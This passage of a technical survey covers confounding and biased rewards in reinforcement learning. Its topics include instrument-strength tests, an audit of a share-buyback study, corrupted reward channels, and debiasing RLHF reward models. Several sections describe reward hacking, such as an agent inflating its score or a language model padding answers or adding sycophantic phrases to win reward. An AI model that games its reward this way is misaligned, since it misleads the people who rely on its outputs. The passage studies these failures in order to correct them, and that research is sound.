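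Current features are always available, so this instrument requires no extra data. But it corrects only for randomness in the next state. If the reward error is related to the current state and action, it is also related to their features, and the instrument is invalid. On the robot's rainy log, the method would give the same reversed values as Q-learning. The estimator of Lu and colleagues uses φ̄(Z) as the instrument instead of the current features, and it reduces to the older method when Z is the current state and action.

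Many deep reinforcement learning systems instead avoid the problem by holding the next state's estimated value fixed while fitting the current state's value, then updating the estimate and repeating. This makes the random next state part of the outcome, where noise does not bias the fit. Chen and colleagues argue that this is why the technique works, although engineers adopted it for stability.

### Tests with neural networks

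Using neural networks requires a nonlinear version of the instrumental regression. *Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression* (2020) showed how to write off-policy evaluation in this form. Chen and colleagues then compared six nonlinear instrumental methods with three alternatives: direct least squares, which ignores the endogeneity; fitted Q evaluation, which holds the next value fixed as described above; and a variant that estimates the whole distribution of returns.

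The first experiment used a chain of 100 states in which the learner moved right half the time and otherwise stayed put. With 100,000 recorded steps, Bradtke and Barto's method closely matched the true values, while direct least squares was badly biased. The bias disappeared when every move succeeded, as expected, because the next state was then certain. With much less data, the two methods were about equally inaccurate.

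The main tests used seven simulated tasks, from catching falling blocks to making a humanoid figure run. The researchers added six levels of randomness to each task, making 42 environments. They tried up to 100 settings for each method and ran the chosen setting with five random seeds.

The easier tests used three of the tasks and data from a policy close to the one being evaluated. Distributional fitted Q evaluation was the most accurate method. AGMM, the best instrumental method, performed about as well as ordinary fitted Q evaluation. Like instrumental value iteration, AGMM trains one network to estimate values against another that detects patterns in the errors. Direct least squares became less accurate as randomness increased in two of the three tasks. Three of the six instrumental methods also did poorly, so using an instrument did not guarantee a good estimate.

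The harder tests covered all seven tasks and used data from a different learner's training, including its early mistakes. No method was best on every task. AGMM was the most accurate on the running humanoid, where both versions of fitted Q evaluation failed, but it was less accurate on several other tasks. Direct least squares was the most dependable overall, with few large errors, although its median error was somewhat higher. Chen and colleagues suggest that poor coverage and the difficulty of fitting the networks outweighed the bias the instruments removed.

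None of these environments had a biased reward or a hidden confounder. The results are evidence about fitting nonlinear instrumental regressions to large logs, which any neural-network correction for confounding would also require. *Learning Deep Features* predicted that its method would also be valuable when there are hidden confounders, but these experiments don't test that.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

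Flexible models are a particular problem for two-stage methods because first-stage mistakes carry over into the second stage. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) addresses this with double machine learning. The method fits the first stage on one part of the data and applies it to another, so it can't benefit from memorising noise. It also uses a formula in which small first-stage mistakes largely cancel, so a mistake of size 0.1 would contribute an error of order 0.01 to the result.

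Shao applied the method to one-step decisions, including a simulated version of the airline-ticket problem with fuel costs as the instrument, and reported better results than earlier methods. A separate part of the thesis covers sequences of decisions, but there the program imitates an expert instead of learning from rewards.

The hospital with ten years of records may also lack a single dataset with everything it needs. One hospital's records might include an instrument for the choice of treatment, while another's are better for learning how patients' conditions change. In 2026, Junyi Liao and colleagues developed a way to combine such datasets. Their method uses instruments in some datasets and proxy variables (recorded traces of the hidden factor) in others, then pessimistically chooses a policy for the setting where it will be used.

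The method requires knowing which parts of the process are the same in every setting. If patients respond to a drug in the same way at two hospitals but doctors prescribe it differently, the effect estimated at one hospital can be used at the other. If the response differs, the method needs another source of information about it. For sequences of decisions, the method also assumes normally distributed transitions. Numerical experiments in the paper support the method.

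Researchers can rarely tell from a real log whether a correction worked, because they don't know what the new policy would have earned. Simulated environments avoid this problem when the hidden factor is known to the researchers. In 2025, Da Costa Cunha and colleagues released eleven test environments for causal methods, including confounded versions of blackjack, drug dosing and pricing. Their proxy-variable method for confounded logs earned 65% more reward under confounding.

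## Checking the correction and acting when it fails

Since a real log offers no true value to compare with the corrected one, an analyst has to check the instrument instead.

### First-stage strength

The usual measure of an instrument's strength is the first-stage F-statistic. With one instrument, it is the square of the ratio of the first-stage slope to its standard error. In the bonus example, where heads adds 1 to the bonus, the platform needs about 40 evenings to reach an F of 10. If heads added only 0.01, it would need about 400,000 evenings.

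The traditional threshold for the F-statistic is 10, which Londschien (2025), in *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression*, traces to a 1997 result by Staiger and Stock. For one instrument and one endogenous variable, an expected F above 10 keeps the bias of 2SLS to at most 10% of the least-squares bias in large samples. It also ensures that 95% confidence intervals contain the true value at least 85% of the time, so they may miss it up to 15% of the time instead of the nominal 5%.

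Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2020), in *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV*, calculated that a true 5% error rate requires either an F above 104.7 or, if the analyst keeps the threshold of 10, an interval of 3.43 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. When they applied both rules to single-instrument results in the *American Economic Review*, at least half of the results that had looked significant with F above 10 no longer did. A less conservative procedure, which adjusts the interval to the observed F, kept almost four-fifths of the originally significant results.

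These rules guard against the worst case. Lee and colleagues show that the ordinary interval is valid at any F if the correlation between the first-stage error and the outcome error is at most 0.565 in absolute value. But that correlation comes from the hidden confounder, so the analyst can't assume it is small. In the bonus example it is 1, because busy evenings entirely account for both errors.

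Keane and Neal (2023), in *Instrument strength in IV estimation and inference*, found that even when F is in the thousands, 2SLS standard errors are too small in exactly those samples where the estimate lands near the biased least-squares value. Keane and Neal (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments*, add that when F is between 10 and 20, least squares will often be closer to the truth than 2SLS.

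Both papers recommend the Anderson-Rubin test, which remains valid however weak the instrument is. To test a candidate effect b, the analyst subtracts bA from the observed reward and checks whether the remainder varies with the instrument. In the bonus example, subtracting 2A leaves an average of 0 after both heads and tails, so the test does not reject 2. Subtracting 3.6A, the least-squares answer, leaves an average of −3.2 after tails and −4.8 after heads, so with enough evenings the test rejects 3.6. The confidence interval contains every candidate the test does not reject. With a very weak instrument, the interval may be infinitely wide, correctly reflecting that the data contain almost no information about the effect.

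The F-statistic is harder to use with a Q-function. *Extrapolating LATE with Weak IVs* (2025) notes that the rule of thumb applies only to one endogenous variable and errors of constant variance. A learner with the features A, SA and A² has three endogenous variables. An instrument can predict each of them well and still not separate their effects, as happened with the delivery platform's coin. The Cragg-Donald test, which Londschien describes as a multivariate extension of the F-test, checks for this problem by measuring how well the instruments predict the worst-predicted combination of features.

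You can't tell from any first-stage statistic whether the instrument affects the reward by another route. *Testing Whether Flexible Controls Change the IV Estimate* (2026), which studies models that adjust too crudely for background variables, describes cases where the first-stage F is large and accurate but the estimate is biased. In other cases, the crude adjustment that causes the bias also inflates the F.

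### Looking for violations of exclusion

If there are more instruments than endogenous variables, an over-identification test can compare the instruments' estimates. Suppose the platform tosses two coins every evening and each adds a unit to the bonus when it lands heads. Each coin gives its own estimate of the bonus's effect, and the test checks whether the two differ by more than chance would explain. The test can't be used with a single coin, because the estimate makes the leftover reward exactly uncorrelated with that coin, even if the coin is invalid.

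Two invalid instruments can agree. If higher bonuses lead riders to press customers for ratings, as in the earlier variant of the example, both coins will give an effect of 3 instead of 2, and the test won't detect the error. When instruments disagree, the test doesn't identify which one is invalid. For the action with two separable parts, A₁ gave the correct effect of 1 and A₂ gave 1.6, but an analyst with only those two numbers couldn't tell which was correct. Two valid instruments may also disagree because they influence different people. *A Double Bind* (2026), a study of research funding in the social sciences, reports F-statistics from about 23 to 553 along with over-identification tests, and rightly warns that these tests don't prove all its instruments are valid.

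A placebo test looks for an effect where a valid instrument can't have one. For example, a coin toss can't affect orders that arrived before it. If there are more of those earlier orders on evenings with heads, something is wrong with the toss. Dispatchers may be tossing again on busy evenings, for instance.

Another version uses cases where the instrument can't move the action. Suppose one district always pays the same bonus, but the platform still tosses the coin there and announces the result. If ratings in that district are better after heads than after tails, the announcement must be affecting ratings directly. If there are also more users the day after heads than the day after tails, transition irrelevance fails as well.

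Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. The tests can easily miss an error caused by the action, because riders whose bonus never changes have no new reason to press customers for ratings. The tests must also be precise enough to detect a violation that matters, and with a weak instrument even a very small violation can matter.

### How much damage a small leak does

Suppose a one-unit increase in the instrument raises the action by π, and also adds δ to the observed reward directly. An instrumental-variable estimate attributes the whole change in reward to the action, so in a large sample its bias is

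δ / π

With a leak δ of 0.05 and a first-stage slope π of 0.1, the bias after correction is δ/π = 0.5. If least squares had a bias of 0.3, the correction made the estimate worse.

| First-stage slope π | Bias from a leak of 0.05 | Leak at which the correction is no better than an uncorrected bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

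More data makes this harder to notice. If the instrument and the action both have a variance of 1, a slope of 0.1 gives an F of about 1,000 with 100,000 observations. That passes every threshold above, but the bias is still 0.5, and the confidence interval is narrow and centered on the wrong value.

The analyst doesn't know δ but can work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. In the bonus example, a unit of bonus costs 3 and the estimated effect using the coin is 2, so the platform should cut bonuses. That would be a mistake only if the true effect were above 3, which would require heads to lower the observed reward directly by more than 1, and it is hard to see why a coin would do that. If heads raised the bonus by only 0.1, directly lowering the observed reward by just over 0.1 would be enough to make the cut a mistake, so the conclusion would be much less secure.

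In a sequential problem, a leak into the next state also biases the estimate. The message telling customers about extra earnings added 0.45 to the estimated value of a unit of bonus. If the slope were 0.1 instead of 1, it would add 4.5.

### An audit of the share-repurchase study

Li and colleagues applied IV-Q-learning to companies buying back their own shares. A buyback divides a company's earnings among fewer shares. A company about to report $2.99 per share when analysts forecast $3.00 can therefore reach the forecast by buying back about 0.3% of its shares. Such companies have an unusually strong reason to buy, so the instrument is whether the company would have narrowly missed the forecast without the buyback.

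The state is earnings per share, and the action is the repurchase amount as a share of the firm's market value. The intended reward is the value the firm created in that period, including research, reputation and other value that doesn't appear in its accounts. The observed reward comes from abnormal stock returns, meaning returns beyond the market's, over the five days around the earnings announcement. Across the 5,666 repurchases, firms spent an average of 1.5% of their market value, while the learned optimum was 3.4% and hardly depended on earnings.

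Li and colleagues conclude from the reported F of 12.19 that their instruments are not weak. This F is above the traditional threshold but in the range where Keane and Neal expect least squares to be closer to the truth in many cases. It also comes from a static regression with one endogenous variable, whereas the Q-function has three features that involve the action.

This matters because the learned optimum depends on the ratio between the weights on A and A². The instrument is a yes-or-no variable, so if a near miss raises the average repurchase and the average squared repurchase by amounts that don't depend on earnings, the data determine only a combination of the two weights, and the optimum could be almost anything. Real firms' responses probably vary somewhat with earnings, but we can't tell from an F of 12.19 whether they vary enough. An over-identification test isn't possible either,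 because there are six features and six instruments.

Exclusion is a bigger problem, since a near miss could easily affect announcement returns directly. The returns cover the days when investors learn about the firm's earnings, and a firm that needed a buyback to reach its forecast earned less than analysts expected. Investors who notice this may value the shares less, regardless of the size of the buyback. For example, if a near miss raised repurchases by 0.5% of firm value and directly lowered returns by 0.1 percentage points, the estimated effect of each 1% repurchased would be 0.2 percentage points too low.

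The buyback can also cause an error itself. Li and colleagues say that firms repurchase shares partly to avoid the price drop that usually follows a missed forecast. If avoiding the drop creates no lasting value, the buyback raises the observed reward but not the intended one. As derived earlier, no instrument that works through the action can remove such an error.

A third difficulty is that the sample contains only firms that bought shares. Firms without a near miss needed some other reason to buy, such as a belief that their shares were cheap, and that belief may also predict returns. A near miss could therefore be related to undervaluation in the sample even if the two are unrelated among all firms. In the same way, the randomly sent email became correlated with visitors' moods once the data included only people who had seen one banner.

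Transition irrelevance requires that a near miss carry no information about next quarter's earnings, given this quarter's earnings and the repurchase. But if two firms both earn $2.99 per share and analysts forecast $3.00 for one and $2.80 for the other, the firm that narrowly missed may well have had better prospects. Managers who are about to miss a forecast may also postpone spending, which moves costs into the next quarter.

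Li and colleagues have a reasonable defence of the basic idea. Whether a firm just meets a forecast or misses it by a cent is largely luck, so firms on either side should have similar prospects and have faced similar expectations from analysts. The instrument comes from a 2016 study by Almeida and colleagues, which built on earlier evidence that repurchases jump at this threshold. Li and colleagues treat short-term market sentiment as the error to be removed, so they don't mistake announcement returns for value. Their results barely change for discount factors from 0.85 to 0.99, which may mean that next quarter's earnings have little effect on them.

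However, luck only makes the near miss independent of what came before it, and the returns come afterwards. The randomly sent letter to physicians about flu vaccines had the same weakness. The defence also depends on a narrow margin around the forecast, and the description of the sample doesn't specify one. A stronger study would compare firms within a cent or two of their forecasts, include firms that bought nothing, and measure value over several years. It could also include a placebo test on returns from the previous quarter.

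Even with a perfect instrument, the gap between 1.5% and 3.4% would measure reinforcement bias only if firms had chosen their repurchases by repeatedly retraining on a biased reward.

A rough calculation suggests that learning didn't produce the gap, at least not in the way the delivery example describes. In that example, retraining leads to 1/(1 − β) times the best action. For firms to end up at 1.5/3.4, or 44% of the optimum, β would have to be about −1.27, but retraining converges only for β between −1 and 1. Share repurchases may follow a different model, but that model would have to explain how learning produced the gap. Older firms were also further from the estimated optimum, while firms that had made more repurchases were closer, so the data don't show a simple effect of experience.

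The study does show how to run IV-Q-learning on real records. It isn't good evidence that companies should more than double their buybacks.

### Measuring the intended reward on a sample

If no instrument passes these checks, the most dependable alternative is to measure the intended reward directly on some occasions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) discusses a version in which the learner occasionally receives a careful human evaluation. For each action, the analyst measures the intended reward on randomly chosen occasions, calculates how much the observed reward exceeds it on average, and subtracts that average from the action's observed reward.

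This works for errors that the action causes. When the delivery robot rings doorbells to raise its score, checking with customers shows that each waiting step scored 1 but was worth 0. It also works for the rainy log, where the average error was −0.8 for deliveries and +0.8 for waiting. Subtracting these errors from the observed averages of 0 and 0.8 gives the true values of 0.8 and 0.

The number of checks needed depends on how much the error varies. The doorbell error is always 1, so a few checks are enough. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, it takes 400 checks per action to estimate its average with a standard error of 0.05. As with automatic checkers, the measurements need to continue as the policy changes. People who know which occasions will be checked may behave better on those occasions.

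Accurate measurement doesn't remove the bias in logs like those of the doctors who treated the sickest patients most aggressively, because every entry is already correct. The hospital would need to randomise treatment, find an instrument, or use one of the methods below.

### Bounds under confounding

Sometimes the data can rule out some values without determining the right one. The log shows what happened when operators delivered. It doesn't show what delivering would have brought on the occasions when they waited, but that reward must lie within the possible range. The researchers who built the masked Pong game, Li and colleagues, use this to calculate a lower bound on the value of each action:

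P(a|s) [ r̃(s,a) + γ Ẽ[V(S′)] ] + (1 − P(a|s)) [ r_min + γ min over s′ of V(s′) ]

Here P(a|s) is how often the log contains action a in state s, r̃ and Ẽ are averages over those occasions, r_min is the lowest possible reward, and V(s) is the highest lower bound among the actions in s. The second part uses the worst case for everything the log doesn't show. Replacing the minimums with maximums gives an upper bound.

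In the robot's rainy log, observed rewards run from −1 to 1.8, and operators chose each action half the time. For a single step, delivering is worth at least 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 and at most 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. Waiting is worth between −0.1 and 1.3. Each range contains the action's true value, 0.8 for delivering and 0 for waiting, but the ranges overlap too much to show which action is better. A cautious learner that picks the action with the higher lower bound will wait, which is the wrong choice. It is guaranteed only an average reward of at least −0.1 per step.

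The bounds are more useful when the logged action in a given state is nearly always the same, because the worst case then gets little weight. In tests on twelve Atari games with confounded recordings, a network trained on the lower bound consistently beat standard deep Q-learning when the learner saw less of the screen than the player it learned from.

Upper bounds can guide a learner that can practise for itself. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses them as the function Φ in the harmless reward additions described earlier, so a poor bound can slow learning but can't change the best policy. In the paper's example of a walking robot, being stable is worth 5.5 and being unstable 5.0. Ordinary estimates from a clumsy demonstrator's data were −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, so using them as Φ would have penalised the robot for regaining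 its balance. With several datasets, the smallest of their upper bounds is the most informative.

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the idea to robots with continuous movements. Its proof requires every action to have a positive probability in every state, but any single value of a continuous action has probability zero. The algorithm therefore relies on approximations, and its output may not be a true bound. It still helped simulated robots learn faster than the alternatives tested.

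All these bounds concern the observed reward. If the action inflates the score, they will contain the inflated value.

### Proxies for the confounder

A log may omit the weather but contain traces of it, such as whether the doormat was damp. Suppose the mat is damp on 80% of rainy occasions and 20% of dry ones. Comparing the actions separately for damp and dry mats would remove only part of the bias, because the mat is an unreliable sign of rain. A second trace in the log can make up for this, such as a morning forecast that influenced the operators but had no direct effect on the mat or the ratings.

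| | Rain forecast | No rain forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries with a damp mat | 77% | 68% |
| Average observed reward for deliveries | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The average reward rises by 0.3 as the share of damp mats falls by 9 percentage points. Half of all mats in the whole log were damp, so the analyst extends the line from 77% down to 50%. This gives −0.1 + 27 × 0.3/9 = 0.8, the true value of delivering. The calculation doesn't require knowing when it rained or how reliable the mat is.

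Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, extend this to long sequences of decisions. They look for a "bridge function" that takes the recorded variables and the first proxy as inputs, and whose average, given the hidden state, equals the true value. The previous state and action serve as the second proxy. Unlike many methods for confounded logs, theirs allows the hidden factor to persist from one step to the next.

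The method rests on four assumptions. The future must depend on the past only through the full current state, including its hidden part. The first proxy must reflect the hidden state and be related to the action only through it, as the choice of hospital might be in medical data. The previous state and action must have no separate effect on the reward or the first proxy. The proxies must contain enough information to distinguish everything about the hidden state that matters. This condition resembles relevance, and weak proxies cause the same problems as weak instruments. For example, if sampling error changed the 77% in the table to 75%, the estimate would rise from 0.8 to about 0.97.

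### Rewards cross-checked from elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a reward signal may be corrupt in some states, and nothing restricts the corruption, no learner can be sure of doing much better than the worst possible one. This is because every intended reward has a mirror image, with good and bad states swapped, that could have produced the same observations. Knowing that only a few states are corrupt isn't enough either. In one example with 100 risky states, even a learner that allows for corruption can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 in reward per step.

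Corrupt rewards are hard to detect partly because a learner normally observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other observation to check an inflated reward against. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. The learner sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. If the learner can also observe each state's reward from the other state, and from both states it sees 0 for the first and 1 for the second, then those must be the true values, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

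In general, the learner can recover the intended reward if it can observe each state's reward from either one source known to be safe or more than 2q sources, where q is the largest number that could be corrupt. If at most one source could be corrupt, three are enough for a majority vote. Comparing sources can expose errors that the action causes, as long as the action doesn't also affect the other sources. For example, a customer's own report would contradict the doorbell score.

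The vote assumes that a source's errors depend on where the observation is made, not on what it describes. Three language models judging an answer may all be misled by the same phrase and outvote a judge that gets it right. Everitt and colleagues point out that a learner can't distinguish a world without corruption from one where every source is corrupt in the same way.

If there is no trustworthy source, the learner can at least optimise less hard. Everitt and colleagues study quantilisation, which means choosing at random among the options with high observed rewards. If 200 options score above 0.9 and at most 10 of them are corrupt, a random choice among them will be corrupt at most 5% of the time, whereas always taking the top score could select a corrupt option every time. The method gives up some reward when the scores are accurate, and it protects the learner only if good options greatly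 outnumber corrupt ones.

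## Correcting reward models learned from human preferences

No automatic checker can grade most of what people ask a language model to write, such as advice or an essay. Developers instead show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model can score any response, and that score serves as the observed reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

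### From choices to a score

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. It assumes that a person gives each response an unseen reward, and that the chance of preferring response y to response y′ for prompt x is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. The probability is 73% for a response whose reward is higher by 1, and 88% for one whose reward is higher by 2. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so we can't estimate that amount from the choices, but it is harmless in a one-step choice.

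Errors that vary between responses to the same prompt do matter. Suppose that, at equal quality, 200 extra words add 0.6 to the reward, so raters choose the longer response 65% of the time. Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify this mild preference. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, a model that was equally likely to write either version will end up writing the longer one about 400 times as often (exp(0.6/0.1) ≈ 400).

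In that example the action causes the error, as when the delivery robot rang the doorbell. But a reward model can overvalue length even if raters don't care about it. Better answers are often longer, and length is easier to detect than accuracy. A reward model that detects accuracy badly will attribute part of accuracy's effect to length, just as a wage regression that omits ability attributes part of ability's effect to schooling. The policy can then earn more reward by writing longer answers that are no more accurate.

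In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) measured how a reward model's accuracy changes when two qualities are correlated in its training data. They took responses already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated choices between them from a reward that gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following a weight of ¾. The reward model was trained only on the texts and the choices. On test pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, its accuracy was 64.5% when the two qualities were uncorrelated in training, 59.7% when their correlation was 0.6, and 57.8% when it was 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

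The choices in this experiment were correct, so the problem was a shortage of informative examples. If the scores are normally distributed, the two qualities favour different responses in half of all pairs when their correlation is zero, but in only 14% when it is 0.9. More data would eventually help with this shortage, but not with a rater who actually prefers longer answers.

### When users' aims shape the prompt and the choice

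Many preference datasets come from users who write their own prompts and then judge the responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a user's aims or background can then be a confounder, because they influence both what the user asks and which response the user prefers.

Suppose half of all users are doctors. Whatever the question, doctors prefer a technical answer to a plain one 80% of the time, and other users 30% of the time. Doctors write 90% of the technical prompts and 10% of the everyday ones. Technical answers will then win 75% of the time on technical prompts and 35% of the time on everyday prompts. If users rated randomly assigned prompts, the figure would be 55% for both. The reward model therefore learns to favor technical answers to technical questions, although the type of question didn't affect anyone's preference. Other users who ask technical questions then get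 technical answers, which they would reject 70% of the time.

The model's predictions are still right on average for the people who currently write each kind of prompt. The bias causes problems when the mix of users changes, or when the system is also supposed to serve the minority well.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The two groups of prompts differ greatly because people trying to provoke harmful answers write different things from people who want help. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier added artificial labels for how a rater with the other aim would choose. These labels let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary ρ, the share of training examples in which the rater's aim matched the type of prompt. At ρ = 0.5 the two are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they always match, as in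 the original data.

They trained three reward models on 30,000 examples each, giving every model the rater's aim but not the type of prompt. The base model takes the aim as an extra input. The multihead model builds a single representation of the text and feeds it to a separate output for each aim. The adversarial model adds a network that predicts the aim from the representation, and trains the representation to make that prediction fail, so that traces of the prompt type disappear. The table gives accuracy (%) on new examples, where guessing would score 50.

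| ρ | Base: aim matches prompt | Base: mismatch | Multihead: match | Multihead: mismatch | Adversarial: match | Adversarial: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9 | 60.0 | 66.0 | 62.9 | 66.3 | 63.7 |
| 0.7 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 67.2 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 62.3 |
| 0.9 | 64.2 | 55.9 | 67.9 | 56.3 | 68.4 | 58.9 |
| 1.0 | 64.1 | 54.9 | 67.9 | 53.8 | 68.4 | 53.5 |

As confounding increases, accuracy rises slightly on matching examples but falls almost to chance on mismatched ones. A developer who tested only on data collected the same way would think the reward model was improving.

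Little of the multihead model's advantage comes from correcting for confounding, since its lead over the base model on mismatched examples shrinks from 2.9 points with no confounding to 0.4 at ρ = 0.9. The adversarial part does seem to address confounding, adding 0.8 points at ρ = 0.5 and 2.6 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1 none of the models works, because the training data contain no examples of a rater with one aim judging the other kind of prompt.

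The three models also had data on what each rater was trying to do, which developers usually lack. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons or inferring their aims from other data. Their gold standard is to assign prompts and responses at random to a representative group of raters.

### Testing the proposed instruments

An instrument might make it unnecessary to record anyone's aims. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) proposes using randomly assigned response templates "that constrain format independently of content" as an instrument for reward models. The estimate would be Cov(Z,Y)/Cov(Z,D), where Z is the template, D the response and Y the true preference. Fokoué offers only this formula, with no experiment to support it.

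Relevance is doubtful. A template that changes only the format doesn't make the answer more accurate or useful, so it can't be used to measure what accuracy or usefulness is worth. Some templates would change quality, such as one that requires the model to check its working before it answers, but they would also change the content.

The exclusion restriction is a bigger problem, because raters see the format. Suppose a template raises quality by 0.1, each unit of quality adds 1 to the rating, and the neat layout directly adds 0.3. The estimated effect of quality is then (0.1 + 0.3)/0.1 = 4 instead of 1. Most of the template's effect on the rating comes from layout, a surface feature whose influence the instrument was supposed to remove.

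The formula also needs data that nobody has. Its numerator uses the true preference, but developers have only ratings. Its denominator uses a numerical measure of each response's quality. If developers had that measure, they could use it as the reward.

Random templates would be more useful for measuring the effect of format. If the same content is randomly laid out as bullet points or paragraphs, any difference in win rate comes from the layout. If the bulleted version wins 60% of the time, bullets add ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 units of reward, which the developer can subtract. This is an ordinary randomised experiment. The correction requires that the rewriting leave the content unchanged, and that the developer not want to reward bullet points, which some readers find clearer.

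Randomly choosing which language model writes each response satisfies the relevance condition, since some models write better answers than others. It violates the exclusion restriction, because the models' responses also differ in length, tone, formatting and confidence. An analyst could add these features to the regression and use several models as instruments. The models would then have to differ in as many independent ways as there are features, and the regression would have to include every feature that raters notice.

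A cleaner approach is to vary one thing within a response. A developer could randomly replace one fact in a correct answer with a false one of the same length, which changes accuracy and almost nothing else. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting such pairs, which differ in a single factor. The experiment still measures only how much accuracy affects ratings. If raters rarely spot false facts, the measured effect will be correct but small, even though the designers want accuracy to count for a lot.

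Randomly assigning raters fails the relevance test, because changing the rater doesn't change the response. It is still worth doing because it breaks the link between a user's aims and the prompts that user judges. This removes that confounding directly, as tossing a coin did for the delivery robot.

Comparing raters can also help separate what they all value from individual quirks. If one rater responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and flattery, they share accuracy and clarity. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that such shared features can in principle be recovered if each rater's reward is a weighted sum of features and the weights vary enough. The shared features are the right ones only if every rater responds to everything that should count and no unwanted feature influences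 every rater. If all raters like long answers, for example, the method can't distinguish length from quality.

A brief search of preprints found no study that trained a reward model with an instrumental variable, although one may exist. The closest work is by Xia and colleagues, who, according to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, tried in 2024 to use an already trained reward model as the instrument for an intervention on a language model.

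### Corrections without an instrument

Researchers have instead tried to make the reward model ignore unwanted features. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add a penalty during training. For length, they sort responses into bins by length and compare reward distributions between every pair of bins, with a larger penalty when the distributions differ more. The unconditional version compares all responses together, while the conditional version compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

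The unconditional penalty makes sense if length is unrelated to quality. If long answers tend to be more complete, forcing the two distributions together also removes the reward for completeness. The conditional version is less drastic because it allows long responses to be preferred more often. Wang and colleagues note that matching distributions are necessary but not sufficient for a reward that does not depend on length.

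To test sycophancy, they put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen response 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this share to 63% and the conditional one to 20%. However, the user had suggested the correct answer in these prompts, so the phrase was true. The test therefore shows that the penalty can make a model use the phrase less often, but not that it stops a model from agreeing with false claims.

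The penalty can also reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data that tied positive reviews to one topic, such as food. On restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty cut the measured bias due to mentions of price from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy to between 97% and 99%. On film reviews, it also reduced bias, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned a given topic fell from 74% to 58%. The unconditional penalty raised this average to 88% but removed less of the bias.

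This approach works only for biases that someone has named in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model meant to work without naming them. The model splits its internal representation of a response into two parts and calculates the reward from the first alone. Another network is trained to predict raters' choices from the second part, and training the reward model removes from that part the information that makes the prediction possible. The two parts together must still contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation, and a further penalty limits how much the first part can hold.

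A language model trained with this reward averaged 74.0% on two mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8% with an ordinary reward model and 72.5% with the best alternative. Yang and colleagues also biased the training data by putting "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses, then added the phrase at random to the test responses. On the test sets closest to the training data, the ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than after clean training, while theirs was 1.7 points less accurate.

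It isn't obvious why the method should remove this kind of bias. The phrase predicts raters' choices, so the adversarial network pushes it out of the second part and, if anything, into the first part, which determines the reward. Only the limit on information could keep it out of the first part, and that limit discards whatever predicts choices least, which may not be the least important information. The good result is evidence only about this phrase, and the design doesn't ensure that the first part contains only things the designers care about.

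A third approach alters a reward model after training. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with a response's length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt's wording, exclamation marks or bold text. They then fix each of these neurons at its median value, so that responses of different lengths produce the same signal in them. The fixed neurons make up less than 2% of the total.

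The intervention had only a small effect on test accuracy. With a reward model called FsfairX, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 86.68% to 86.80%, whereas simply subtracting a penalty for length raised it to 89.67%. On pairs where the better response was shorter, the intervention raised accuracy by 0.09 points and the length penalty raised it by 7.2.

The intervention looks better when the reward model is used for training. Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to label data for Llama-3-8B, then compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Fixing the neurons raised the trained model's win rate from 49.7% to 51.2%, and from 37.8% to 39.5% after adjusting for length. The length penalty raised the adjusted rate more, to 44.0%, but lowered the plain win rate to 46.9%. The ranking of the two corrections therefore depends on whether the test is of the reward model or of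 the language model trained with it.

### A length penalty that produced overconfidence

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that this discrepancy is a general problem. Unwanted features are correlated with one another, so when a correction stops rewarding one of them, training may push the policy toward another. They call this reward bias substitution.

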